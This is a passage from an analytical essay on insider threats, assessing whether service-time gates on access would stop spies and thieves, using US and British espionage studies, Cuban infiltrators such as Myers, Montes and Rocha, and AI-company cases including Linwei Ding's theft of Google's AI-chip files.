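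Even nine may be too many, because the category could include people who were already employees when they turned. One of its examples is refusing a promotion to keep access to classified information, which an employee could do after turning. An earlier study from the same centre, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), covered 150 spies and also concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to commit espionage.

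These figures cover only insiders who were caught, and infiltrators may be harder to catch. A foreign service can train an infiltrator before she applies, and she already has a way to contact it. An employee who turns alone has to find a buyer, who may be an undercover agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that authorities catch half of all turned insiders but only a tenth of infiltrators. If 6% of the insiders they caught were infiltrators, infiltrators would make up about 24% of the total, still a minority.

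The British figure also covers many kinds of wrongdoing. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) lists theft of company assets, unauthorised disclosure, sabotage and the corruption of an organisation's processes as insider acts. Few people would spend years getting a job to steal office equipment. Infiltration is presumably more common at organisations that hold something a foreign state wants, such as leading AI developers.

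### Americans who spied

The centre's broadest study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), uses press reports, biographies and other published sources to examine 209 people. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related crime. Herbig also included people who had defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if there was clear evidence against them. She divided the 209 into three cohorts by the year they began spying.

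| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Most of the 67 people in the latest cohort volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends eight and relatives three. Teaching staff to recognise approaches from foreign agents would therefore address only about a quarter of cases like these. But recruits may do more damage than volunteers. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the Americans whom foreign services recruited between 1947 and 2001 managed to pass information.

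Volunteers are easier to intercept because they have to make the first contact. About a quarter of the latest cohort did so through a foreign embassy, although the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the most likely ones. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 28 of the 83 dealt with an undercover agent or informant. Investigators can arrange such an encounter only with someone who is looking for a buyer or has already attracted their attention, so the published cases probably overrepresent clumsy volunteers.

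Some of the decline in long espionage careers, which Herbig calls "heartening", may be an illusion created by her data ending in 2015. Anyone who began after 2010 could not have spied for five years by then, and the data omit people who began earlier but had not been caught. Several spies from earlier periods came to light only after the centre's previous report in 2008. The 18% is likely to rise as investigators find more of the patient spies.

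The cohorts also include different mixes of offences. Traditional espionage, in which someone passes secrets to a foreign government, made up about 95% of cases in the first two cohorts but 78% in the third, because prosecutors had begun to treat more leaks, illegal exports and similar offences as espionage. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold increase in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute.

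A gate on access would have missed many of these people for a different reason. In the latest cohort, 43% held no security clearance when they began. Of the 62 such people across all three cohorts, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. A former employee of an AI company could remember a good deal about how it trains its models, though nobody could memorise the weights.

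### What other people noticed

Jaros and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could have intervened earlier. They studied people arrested after 19 November 1985 who had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. All but one were current or former defence employees, service members or contractors. Two researchers independently coded each case on 392 variables, using only public information, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

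At least one of ten signs taken from research on preventing violence appeared in 65 of the 83 cases. Twenty-one people had discussed what they were doing with someone other than an accomplice or handler, usually a friend or colleague. Twenty had a setback at work that contributed to their decision, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance. For eight, the contributing event was in a marriage or relationship.

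Other people noticed worrying or changed behaviour in 32 of the 83 cases. Somebody reported it in 23 of them, and there is no evidence that anyone did in the other nine. In the remaining 51 cases, the published record contains no sign that anyone noticed anything. Some colleagues may have had suspicions that never became public, but a company that relies on staff to report one another should expect to miss many insiders.

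These signs appeared before an arrest, but not necessarily before the offence. A person who confides in a friend about stealing documents has usually already stolen some. The study also had no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom have been through a demotion or divorce. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had at least one of the problems that American officials consider when granting clearances, but warned that such problems are too common to predict espionage. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 employees are spies and that 10% of the honest ones have such a problem. Officials would have to investigate about 10,000 people to find eight spies.

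Colleagues who notice something often keep quiet. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tested whether employees would report suspicious messages, using three modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more obvious than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* found that employees reported such incidents at a rate of no more than 39%. They seem even less likely to report a friend than a suspicious message from a stranger.

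Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, compared ten espionage cases with seven thefts or acts of sabotage at nuclear and radiological facilities. They found a strong culture of reporting in three of the espionage cases and none of the nuclear ones. At one Russian plant, workers excused colleagues who were stealing isotopes, saying there was no other way to make money. The researchers chose the espionage cases for their lessons, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

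### How long before someone turns

A 24-month gate would be much more useful if most employees who turn did so in their first year, because they might start with whatever they could reach, and the company could catch some of them before they got access to anything valuable. Checking whether this happens would require data on the time from hiring to first offence.

In the American studies, Herbig instead measures how long people spied, and Jaros and colleagues measure the time from the start of the offence to the arrest. Of the 79 people with known dates in the latter study, 32 were arrested within two years and 68 within ten. (The summary puts "most" cases under two years, but 32 of 79 is only 41%.) An employee who turned after 15 years and was arrested six months later would count as a short case in both studies, although any practical time gate would have let him through long before he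 turned.

A person's age roughly limits how long they can have served. Seven of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s were under 20, so few of those seven could have completed a two-year wait. In the latest cohort, nobody was under 20, only 16% were in their twenties, and just over half were 40 or older. If people had kept starting to spy as young as they did in the 1980s, a time gate would have delayed many more of them.

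But the young spies of the 1980s mostly failed. Many were junior members of the armed forces who wanted money and never managed to pass anything on. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the Americans who succeeded were older, better educated, more often civilians and more likely to be married. A gate that mainly excluded the young would therefore have stopped many people who were likely to fail anyway.

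Age does not reveal how long someone has been in a particular job, and the individual cases that Herbig describes vary widely:

- Randy Jeffries had worked for two months as a messenger at a Washington transcription company when he took classified testimony in 1985 and offered it to the Soviets. He had no clearance, but his employer had him tear up secret papers for a dumpster in an alley.
- Hassan Abujihaad joined the US Navy in 1995 and began writing to a jihadist website around October 2000. A court later convicted him of passing it classified information.
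- Benjamin Bishop was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her secrets about nuclear war plans and missile defence. He had recently retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel and was working as a contractor.

A 24-month gate would have excluded Jeffries, but only if his employer had enforced it better than it enforced its other rules. Abujihaad would have passed the gate about three years before he contacted the website. The gate would have excluded Bishop unless his Army career counted towards the wait. An AI developer would also have to decide whether earlier work counts when a contractor joins the permanent staff or an engineer arrives with a long record at another company.

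A time gate seems most useful against temporary workers, who were involved in two of the seven nuclear cases that Camp and Williams studied. But it would not have stopped one of them, David Learned Dale, who stole uranium oxide from a plant in North Carolina a few months before his job was due to end. He already had no permission to enter the uranium store, and got in by arriving with the night shift and going through an unlocked door.

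### When access goes to the longest-serving

Suppose a company's employees have between zero and six years' service, spread evenly, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning in any year. If nobody catches those who turn, about 3 in every 1,000 employees will have turned. Among those with at least two years' service, the figure is about 4 in 1,000. Giving access only to this group therefore raises the risk per person with access by a third, because its members have had longer to turn.

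This calculation leaves out infiltrators, whose numbers the gate may reduce, and assumes that long-serving staff are as likely to turn in any given year as new staff. They might be less likely to turn, because they have friends at the company and more to lose, or more likely, because they might have accumulated grievances or debts. If the company catches people soon after they turn, the number of undetected insiders stops growing with length of service. Even then, the gate helps only if enough people turn early and the company catches them before month 24.

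Someone who has already turned can also pass a gate and gain more access. Soviet intelligence recruited Glenn Michael Souther in 1980, while he was a US Navy photographer in Italy with fairly limited access to secrets. By 1984 he was a reservist at a Top Secret Navy facility, where his normal work gave him much of what he passed on. Camp and Williams report that his former wife had told investigators about the spying in 1982, but they discounted what she said. A girlfriend they interviewed for his clearance in 1983 compared the conversation to a five-minute job interview at Kmart. None of his colleagues reported him in nearly a decade.

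Souther turned while he was in the Navy, but he was already a spy when he joined the facility in 1984, so to the facility he was an infiltrator. The same could happen at an AI developer. An engineer who turns in month 10 still has to behave well for 14 months before she gets access to the weights. From then on, all the models of a patient infiltrator apply to her, except that the company's hiring checks could not have caught her because she had not yet turned.

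In seven of the ten espionage cases, the spies took what they needed in the course of their normal duties. The other three tried to get more access, which drew the attention of colleagues and investigators. Giving people everything they might eventually need once they have served long enough has the disadvantage that they have less need to take that risk.

Motives can keep changing after the first offence. David Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin, was disgruntled and apparently took money from Russia. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* explains that people often start spying for reasons other than money, but get used to the extra income and carry on after the original grievance has faded. Smith's access was legitimate but low-level, so he might never have reached a gate designed to protect the most sensitive material.

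### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Herbig and Wiskoff recommended putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff, since so few people join intending to spy. The United States already reinvestigated people with security clearances, but traditionally only about every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. The government has since been replacing these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of criminal, financial and other records.

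The old intervals between checks were a problem because most espionage careers are short. In Herbig's latest cohort, 82% either passed nothing or spied for less than five years, so many of them could have started and finished between two checks. If someone starts at a random time and spies for two years, the chance that a check takes place during the spying is 40% with checks every five years and 20% with checks every ten.

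More frequent checks help only if they can find something. At least six American spies passed a re-examination and kept their clearances while spying. Herbig and Wiskoff comment that this kind of vetting was not designed to detect ongoing espionage. Frequent checks of the same records would presumably have missed some of the six too, though they might have found a new debt or arrest years earlier.

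Debts and arrests are also less common among insiders than one might expect. Money was a motive for 40 of the 83 people whom Jaros and colleagues studied, but only 21 showed any of the financial problems listed in the clearance guidelines. The researchers concluded that greed was a more likely explanation than debt. Twenty-five had engaged in, or been accused of, other criminal conduct, and 12 had problems with alcohol. Automated checks would have had a reasonable chance of flagging some of these people, but much less chance of flagging someone like Bishop, who changed his lover's name to a masculine form when he declared his foreign contacts.

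Organisations can run broader checks before a record appears. After Wayne Couzens, a serving police officer, murdered Sarah Everard, British police forces screened more than 307,000 officers and staff, however long they had served. But screening only describes people as they are on the day. Paul Martin, the security specialist whose views appear in *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, thinks organisations should also help employees with problems that might push them towards betrayal. This help could reach people before they do anything wrong, and it is worth giving to the great majority who never would.

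*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the Defense Department should give all its applicants psychological tests to identify people at risk. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed nine specialists and concluded that this would be premature. The tests are expensive and take a lot of expert time, and applicants have strong reasons to give misleading answers. Testing people only when they apply is also insufficient, because their risk changes over time. The researchers preferred to concentrate on the most sensitive jobs and to reassess employees when colleagues or supervisors raise a concern.

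They also warned that screening can damage morale and discourage people from applying. These harms recur when the checks are continuous, and they affect mostly honest people. An employee who gets divorced or falls into debt may have to explain it to a security officer, and might decide to hide it. Martin argues that staff will not use a reporting system they distrust. If reporting a colleague's troubles is likely to end that colleague's career, employees may stay silent, and the company would lose warnings it could not get from any database.

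Some controls avoid this problem because they do not require judging anyone's character. Jaros and colleagues could determine how 45 of the 83 people had removed material. Seventeen carried it out in a bag such as a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. The researchers therefore recommended random inspections and fewer places where staff could print or copy sensitive files. A government commission had proposed bag searches at defence sites in 1985, but the department did not adopt them, presumably because they were impractical. More than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon every day. An AI developer that keeps its weights in a few data centres has far fewer exits to monitor, although it also has to control what leaves over the network.

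Security measures can also contribute to the problem they are meant to solve. Some of the thefts followed setbacks at work, including revoked clearances. Jaros and colleagues recommended that managers who discipline staff learn to defuse conflict, and that dismissed employees lose access immediately. A time gate could cause similar resentment if a company extended an engineer's wait without explanation or made an exception for a newer colleague. The resentful engineer would still have the access she had already earned.

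## Agents who took government jobs in order to spy

Infiltrators made up at most about a tenth of the insiders in the British and American studies, but they are the people a time gate has the best chance of stopping. In three of the best-documented cases, Cuban intelligence recruited the Americans Kendall Myers, Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha before any of them had access to valuable secrets. Each then got that access through a government job and kept it for at least 16 years.

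### Three recruits

Myers became a contract instructor at the State Department's training institute in 1977. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison*, a Cuban official who had spoken at the institute invited him to Cuba in December 1978. The official, an intelligence officer, recruited Myers and his future wife, Gwendolyn, in 1979. Cuban intelligence then told Myers to look for a job at the State Department or the CIA. He went back to the institute, received a Top Secret clearance in 1985 and started doing some work for the department's intelligence bureau in 1988. From 2001 until he retired in 2007, he was an analyst there with daily access to classified databases.

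Montes had a clerical job at the Justice Department when Cuba recruited her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee* alleges that a fellow graduate student, Velazquez, introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer in December 1984. Nine months later Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). She eventually became its most senior Cuba analyst, according to RANE's *The Cuban Spy Network in the U.S. Government* (2013).

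Rocha, who was born in Colombia, was a student in Chile in 1973 when Cuban intelligence approached him. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint to Revoke Naturalization* (2026) says he earned master's degrees at Harvard and Georgetown to advance his work for Cuba. He became a US citizen in 1978 and joined the State Department in 1981. He later served on the National Security Council, where he had special responsibility for Cuba, and as ambassador to Bolivia.

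| | Myers | Montes | Rocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1979 | December 1984 | about 1973 |
| Start of access | 1985 | September 1985 | November 1981 |
| Wait for access | about 6 years | 9 months | about 8 years |
| End of government job | October 2007 | September 2001 | August 2002 |
| Length of access | about 22 years | 16 years | nearly 21 years |
| Arrest | June 2009 | September 2001 | December 2023 |
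| Sentence | life | 25 years | 15 years |

Making each of them wait another 24 months for access would have removed six of their combined 59 years, or about 10%. A ten-year gate would still have left them about half. The early years were probably the least valuable, since Rocha had been at the State Department for almost 13 years before he joined the National Security Council. A similar gate would do even less to protect model weights. Government secrets accumulate, so a delay at least protects those that go out of date during the wait, but somebody who wants to copy a model needs access only once.

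Myers and Montes were not infiltrators in the simplest sense, because they already worked for the government in minor roles. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Haley (2023) wrote that Rocha had worked for Cuba since at least about 1981, the year he joined the State Department. Rocha admitted to an earlier start when he pleaded guilty. Without that admission, researchers might have classified him as someone who turned shortly after joining. Studies of caught insiders may therefore undercount infiltrators.

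### Who paid for the wait

Rocha told an undercover FBI agent that he got into the State Department "little by little", through a long, disciplined process with help from Cuban intelligence. Cuba probably spent very little on this. The State Department paid Myers at least $1,735,054 in salary while he deceived it. Under the deterrence condition above, a salary this large could mean that no gate would have been long enough to deter Cuba.

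A long wait would also help if it led infiltrators to give up. Rocha described his double life as a "huge sacrifice" that demanded constant self-discipline, but in 2023 he was angry when the undercover agent asked whether he remained loyal. In court the next year he said he no longer saw the world through the radical eyes of his youth, but the recordings make this hard to believe. Still, three people who persisted are poor evidence of how many give up, because an agent who quietly stopped after two years would probably never have appeared in court.

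### What the vetting found

All three passed their vetting. In May 1981, before he joined the State Department, Rocha said on a security form that he had never been an agent of a foreign principal. He gave similar false answers in 1991 and 1999. In 1994, when the FBI was checking him for the National Security Council, he said he had no contact with Cuban nationals. Myers made false statements to background investigators from at least 1983 until 2007. Montes passed a polygraph, according to Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020).

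Honest applicants and spies both deny being foreign agents, so by Bayes' rule a denial leaves the odds that an applicant is a spy unchanged, however often investigators ask. Repeating the questions may even help an infiltrator. Rocha told the undercover agent that he could handle an investigation because he had answered investigators' questions many times on the job and knew how the system worked. Continuous vetting avoids this problem only where it uses information that the employee does not supply.

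The false answers were more useful to prosecutors. Myers pleaded guilty to wire fraud for using false statements to keep drawing his salary, and he and his wife agreed to a judgment for the full amount. His punishment came after nearly 30 years of spying, too late to prevent it.

Better screening might have found something, because much of the incriminating conduct came before these agents had access. Myers had visited Cuba in 1978, and prosecutors allege that Velazquez took Montes there in 1985 for training. Myers had told the State Department that his trip was personal and academic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US couple indicted on charges of spying for Cuba*. If an investigator had asked who invited him, the answer might have revealed his connection to a Cuban official. But Myers could have lied about that too, and academics often have innocent reasons to travel.

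Montes's references were another missed opportunity. RANE reports that she gave Velazquez as a character reference when she applied to the DIA. Velazquez had held a Secret clearance since September 1984, so she presumably seemed trustworthy. If the indictment is right, one Cuban agent was vouching for another. The accounts that supported Jia Tan did something similar, but they were strangers to Collin. Velazquez had a real career and friendship with the applicant, so checking that a referee exists and has known the applicant for years would not have been enough.

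### Two who were stopped early

Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, tried something similar for China. Chinese intelligence officers paid him about $70,000 while he looked for a job in the US government. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice and applied to the CIA in 2007. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before the CIA had hired him. He admitted that during the screening he had concealed his Chinese contacts and the payments, and he received a four-year sentence.

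It is unclear whether the screening exposed Shriver or investigators already suspected him. Either way, he had no access to CIA secrets during his application, which lasted about three years. That is longer than the 24-month gate in the earlier examples, but the engineer in those examples would be inside the company while she waited, reading its code from the first month.

The main advantage of screening over waiting is that screening also covers a period when the applicant may not have expected anyone to check. During a wait after hiring, an infiltrator knows that people may be watching her and can avoid doing anything suspicious. Shriver had already met his handlers and accepted their money when he applied, so investigators had evidence to find. Screening has this advantage only if investigators look beyond the applicant's own answers. Evidence against Rocha, whom Cuba had recruited eight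 years before he joined the State Department, would have been harder to find.

Edward Buchanan, an American airman in training, was much less patient. In 1985 he contacted foreign embassies to offer his services, then told undercover investigators that he planned to spy once his clearance came through. In his case, the delay before access helped because he exposed himself during it. If he had already been cleared, he might have had real secrets to sell. Myers and Montes did not run the same risk of exposure, because they already had handlers when they got their clearances.

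### How investigators found the three Cuban agents

Montes was the only one of the three caught while still in her job. Security officials at the DIA knew her views on foreign policy and worried about her access, but had no reason to think she was passing on secrets. In 1996, when she had been there for almost 11 years, a colleague reported a gut feeling that she might be under Cuban influence. A security officer named Carmichael interviewed her, but she admitted nothing and he let the matter drop.

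Four years later, Carmichael heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the DIA. CNN (2016) reports that the suspect had visited the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay at a particular time. Carmichael looked through a list of DIA employees who had been there on those dates and recognised Montes's name. The FBI also knew from "very sensitive" intelligence that the suspect had bought a particular model of computer in 1996, and an agent called Lapp found a shop's record of selling one to Montes.

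The colleague's suspicion was not enough to expose Montes, but it helped Carmichael recognise her name when better information arrived. This is one of the stronger arguments for observing people over a long period. Identifying her also depended on the DIA and a computer shop keeping records for years. If they had deleted those records after 90 days, as the Wikimedia Foundation does with its connection logs, Carmichael might have had only his earlier suspicion.

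The original lead came from intelligence about Cuba, not from anything Montes had done wrong at work. Investigators of Soviet espionage had relied on similar sources. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) describes how Elizabeth Bentley, a Soviet courier, revealed more than 80 agents to the FBI in 1945, including 27 in the government. Decrypted Soviet messages eventually identified 349 agents by name. An AI developer cannot decrypt a foreign service's messages and is unlikely to receive its defectors, so it would depend on a government to warn it.

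Warnings do not always reach the people who need them. Goodman and Mustian reported in *Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat-turned-spy* (2026) that the CIA knew by 1987 that Cuba had a highly placed agent in the US government, and that some officials suspected Rocha. In 2006 a Cuban defector named him as a spy. The Miami Herald quotes a letter in which the politician Marco Rubio asked why the CIA and FBI had not shared what they knew about Rocha with the State Department.

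The 2006 warning came four years after Rocha left the State Department, too late to shorten his diplomatic career. But it might have kept him away from the US military's Southern Command, whose area includes Cuba. He advised its commander from about 2006 to 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged*.

The FBI eventually tested both Myers and Rocha by sending each of them someone who pretended to work for Cuban intelligence. Myers met this person four times in 2009 and disclosed Top Secret information. Rocha agreed to a meeting on the day he received the first message, in November 2022, and described his decades of work for Cuba. Their responses are much better evidence about loyalty than years of satisfactory work, because an honest colleague would have refused the approach. The test works equally well after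 two years of service or 20. But the FBI already had information about Rocha before it approached him, and an employer that tried this on all its staff would probably lose their trust.

Myers's computer records might have exposed him earlier. In his last 14 months at work, he viewed more than 200 intelligence reports about Cuba, although his job was to analyse Europe, according to a copy of the FBI's affidavit on the blog Tom Diaz Guns and Gangs. Over 75 of them had no substantive information about the countries he covered. Some analysts read widely out of curiosity, so this would not have proved he was spying, but a supervisor could reasonably have asked why he needed the reports. Limiting his access to reports relevant to his work would have protected the others even if nobody suspected him.

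The three agents had about 710 months of access between them, and investigators caught one of them during that time, a rate of about 0.14% a month. At this rate, a 24-month gate would catch about 3% of infiltrators. As a rough comparison, the company in the worked example needed to catch about 1.8% a month to keep the infiltrator share from rising.

The estimate is biased in both directions. The three agents are well known partly because they lasted so long, so including agents caught within a year or two would raise the rate, while including those never caught would lower it. Even so, the true rate would have to be more than ten times the estimate for the gate in the example to break even.

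### Whether long service helped them

Long service brought promotion. Myers went from teaching to full-time intelligence analysis, Montes became the DIA's leading expert on the country she was spying for, and Rocha became an ambassador. They had good reason to do their ordinary work well. Montes's success as an analyst was no more evidence of loyalty than Eostrix's useful edits on Wikipedia were.

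It is harder to tell whether long service also lowered suspicion. The best evidence is the reaction of Félix Rodríguez, the former CIA operative who received the defector's warning about Rocha in 2006. Goodman and Mustian's *Red flags, missed clues* reports that he doubted the warning because Rocha was so respected in Miami. But Rocha's reputation also rested on his education, manner and rank, so a newly appointed ambassador from outside the diplomatic service might have seemed just as unlikely to be a spy.

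Rocha had also spent years pretending to hold right-wing views. People who had known him for a long time may have been more confident of his loyalty than people who had just met him, but part of their evidence was false. The length of an acquaintance is a poor guide to someone's loyalty if they have been pretending throughout.

There is little sign that Montes's seniority protected her. Carmichael dropped his inquiry in 1996 because he had only a colleague's feeling and Montes's denials to go on, and he might have done the same with a new employee. Her long service may even have helped expose her, because it gave colleagues more time to notice something and left more records for investigators to search.

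### Few cases, mostly from one service

Five people are far too few to estimate a success rate for either screening or waiting. Three of them worked for Cuba, and Buchanan never had a real handler. Major and Oleson rank Cuba with Russia and China as the most aggressive foreign powers in seeking US security secrets, but Cuba's methods may not be typical. According to To Vima's *How Cuba Recruits Spies to Penetrate Inner Circles of the U.S. Government*, Fidel Castro was especially interested in US officials of Hispanic background who might sympathise with his government.

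Cuba's agents seem to have acted mainly out of belief. Myers wrote in a diary that he admired Castro before Cuba recruited him. This makes financial checks less useful, because an agent who takes no money has no unexplained income. Spying without pay may not be unusual, since Herbig found that 68% of Americans who began spying after 1990 received no payment. Shriver's payments could have left more evidence, but an intelligence service that pays can also recruit people who do not share its politics.

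Like Cuba, the Soviet Union seems to have been able to place a patient agent in a sensitive job. William Weisband worked for Soviet intelligence from 1934, years before he joined the US Army's codebreakers. Major and Oleson report that he told the Soviets which of their codes the Americans had broken.

The public cases may also be a small part of the total. Lapp, cited in To Vima, says US counterintelligence knew in the early 2000s of more than 100 actual or potential Cuban agents in the country but assigned too few people to investigate them. Some of those suspects were probably innocent, and many may never have sought government work. Even after a spy confesses, there can be gaps in what the government knows. Rocha spent months answering officials' questions after his conviction, but Goodman and Mustian reported in May 2026 that the government was still trying to establish what he had given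 Cuba.

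## Employees accused of stealing AI secrets

Unlike the three Cuban agents, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, seems to have joined in good faith. He had worked there for three years when he began copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. His case went to trial, so the public record is detailed enough to show how time gates of different lengths would have affected him.

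### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding started work at Google on 13 May 2019. He developed software that helped graphics chips run AI workloads in its data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the models that ran on it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he first uploaded Google's files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023.

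The files described the machines on which Google trains its models, including the design of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. This information concerns the training pipeline, and the trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 a year later. The government later put the figure at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

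In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails indicating that the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. He spent nearly five months in China from late October and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for managing clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). His lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

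In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

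The seven theft convictions still stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

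Other thieves have received longer sentences. In November 2025 a judge sentenced the engineer Chenguang Gong to 46 months in prison for stealing technology for detecting missile launches from a Californian company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. In the deterrence condition above, punishment is weighted by the chance of being caught, so a year in prison may not seem like much to someone who hopes to build an AI company. In October 2026 the government also tried to punish those who might benefit by imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

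### Gates of 6, 12, 24 and 36 months

Suppose Google had kept the files from Ding until he had served for a set period, counted from his first day at work.

| Length of gate | Date it would have opened | Time before his first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 November 2019 | 30 months |
| 12 months | 13 May 2020 | 24 months |
| 24 months | 13 May 2021 | 12 months |
| 36 months | 13 May 2022 | 8 days |

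None of these gates would have stopped Ding. The eight days in the last row are probably a coincidence, since there is no sign that Google had a three-year rule. A prosecutor argued at a post-trial hearing that the jury could have traced Ding's plan as far back as May 2022. If it began then, even a perfect examination at month 24 would have found nothing.

A 48-month gate would have opened on 13 May 2023, 11 days after the main series of uploads ended. It might have seriously disrupted Ding's plans, because he was trying to impress investors and couldn't wait as long as an intelligence service could. But Google had hired him to work on the software that many of these files described. He could hardly have done that job for four years without reading about the software, so Google would have had to exempt him from the gate or give the work to someone else.

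### Narrower access and better monitoring

The two sides disagreed about how tightly Google had restricted the files. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the subject could open them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue in the trial. The two claims could describe different documents. If the defence was right, a thief could have opened many of the documents without Ding's job or his three years of service.

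Narrower access might have protected some of the material Ding took. He worked on software for graphics chips, which Google buys from another company, but the files included specifications for two generations of TPU. He may have needed to know something about TPUs, because Google's software managed both kinds of chip, but he probably didn't need the details of their architecture. A rule limiting his access to what his current work required would have protected those details for as long as he worked there. It would have done less to protect the cluster-management software, which was closest to his own job and to Zhisuan's planned product.

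Google logged file transfers and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. Ding converted the material into another form before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also worked slowly. If he took 1,255 documents in just over 11 months, he averaged about 25 a week, which may not have looked like a bulk transfer.

Google first noticed Ding copying files in December 2023, more than 18 months after his first upload, when he copied more to a second personal account while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

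Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It suspended his access and searched his past network activity only then, and the search revealed the earlier uploads. Investigators also discovered that a colleague, at Ding's request, had helped make it look as though Ding was in the office while he was in China.

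The same search on 8 December would presumably have found the same uploads three weeks earlier. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google already had the records it needed and had caught him breaking the rules, but it seems to have accepted his explanation without checking what else he had copied.

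Better monitoring would therefore probably have helped more than narrower access, and much more than a time gate. It would have worked equally well whether Ding started copying in his first month or his tenth year. Google could investigate properly only because it had kept its records for at least 19 months. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the search would have found only the December uploads.

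### A recording device at OpenAI

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

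The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, Bot Mutiny reports. Prosecutors allege that he installed the listening device around 28 September 2026, about 14 months into the job. OpenAI staff found it two days later. The complaint alleges that he returned to the conference room on 5 October and appeared to look where the device had been, and that security staff found a similar one in his bag that day. Officials describe the alleged plot as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

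If the dates are right, he would already have passed gates of 6 and 12 months, but not those of 24 or 36 months. But he had no authority to enter the conference room, so by the prosecutors' account he was ignoring an existing restriction. A longer wait for access to files would not have protected what executives said aloud. It could even make eavesdropping more attractive to someone who does not want to wait.

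OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). This does not show whether a gate on the weights works, because there is no public evidence that the accused employee tried to reach them. The allegations also leave open whether he formed any such plan before or after he joined.

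### Thefts around resignation

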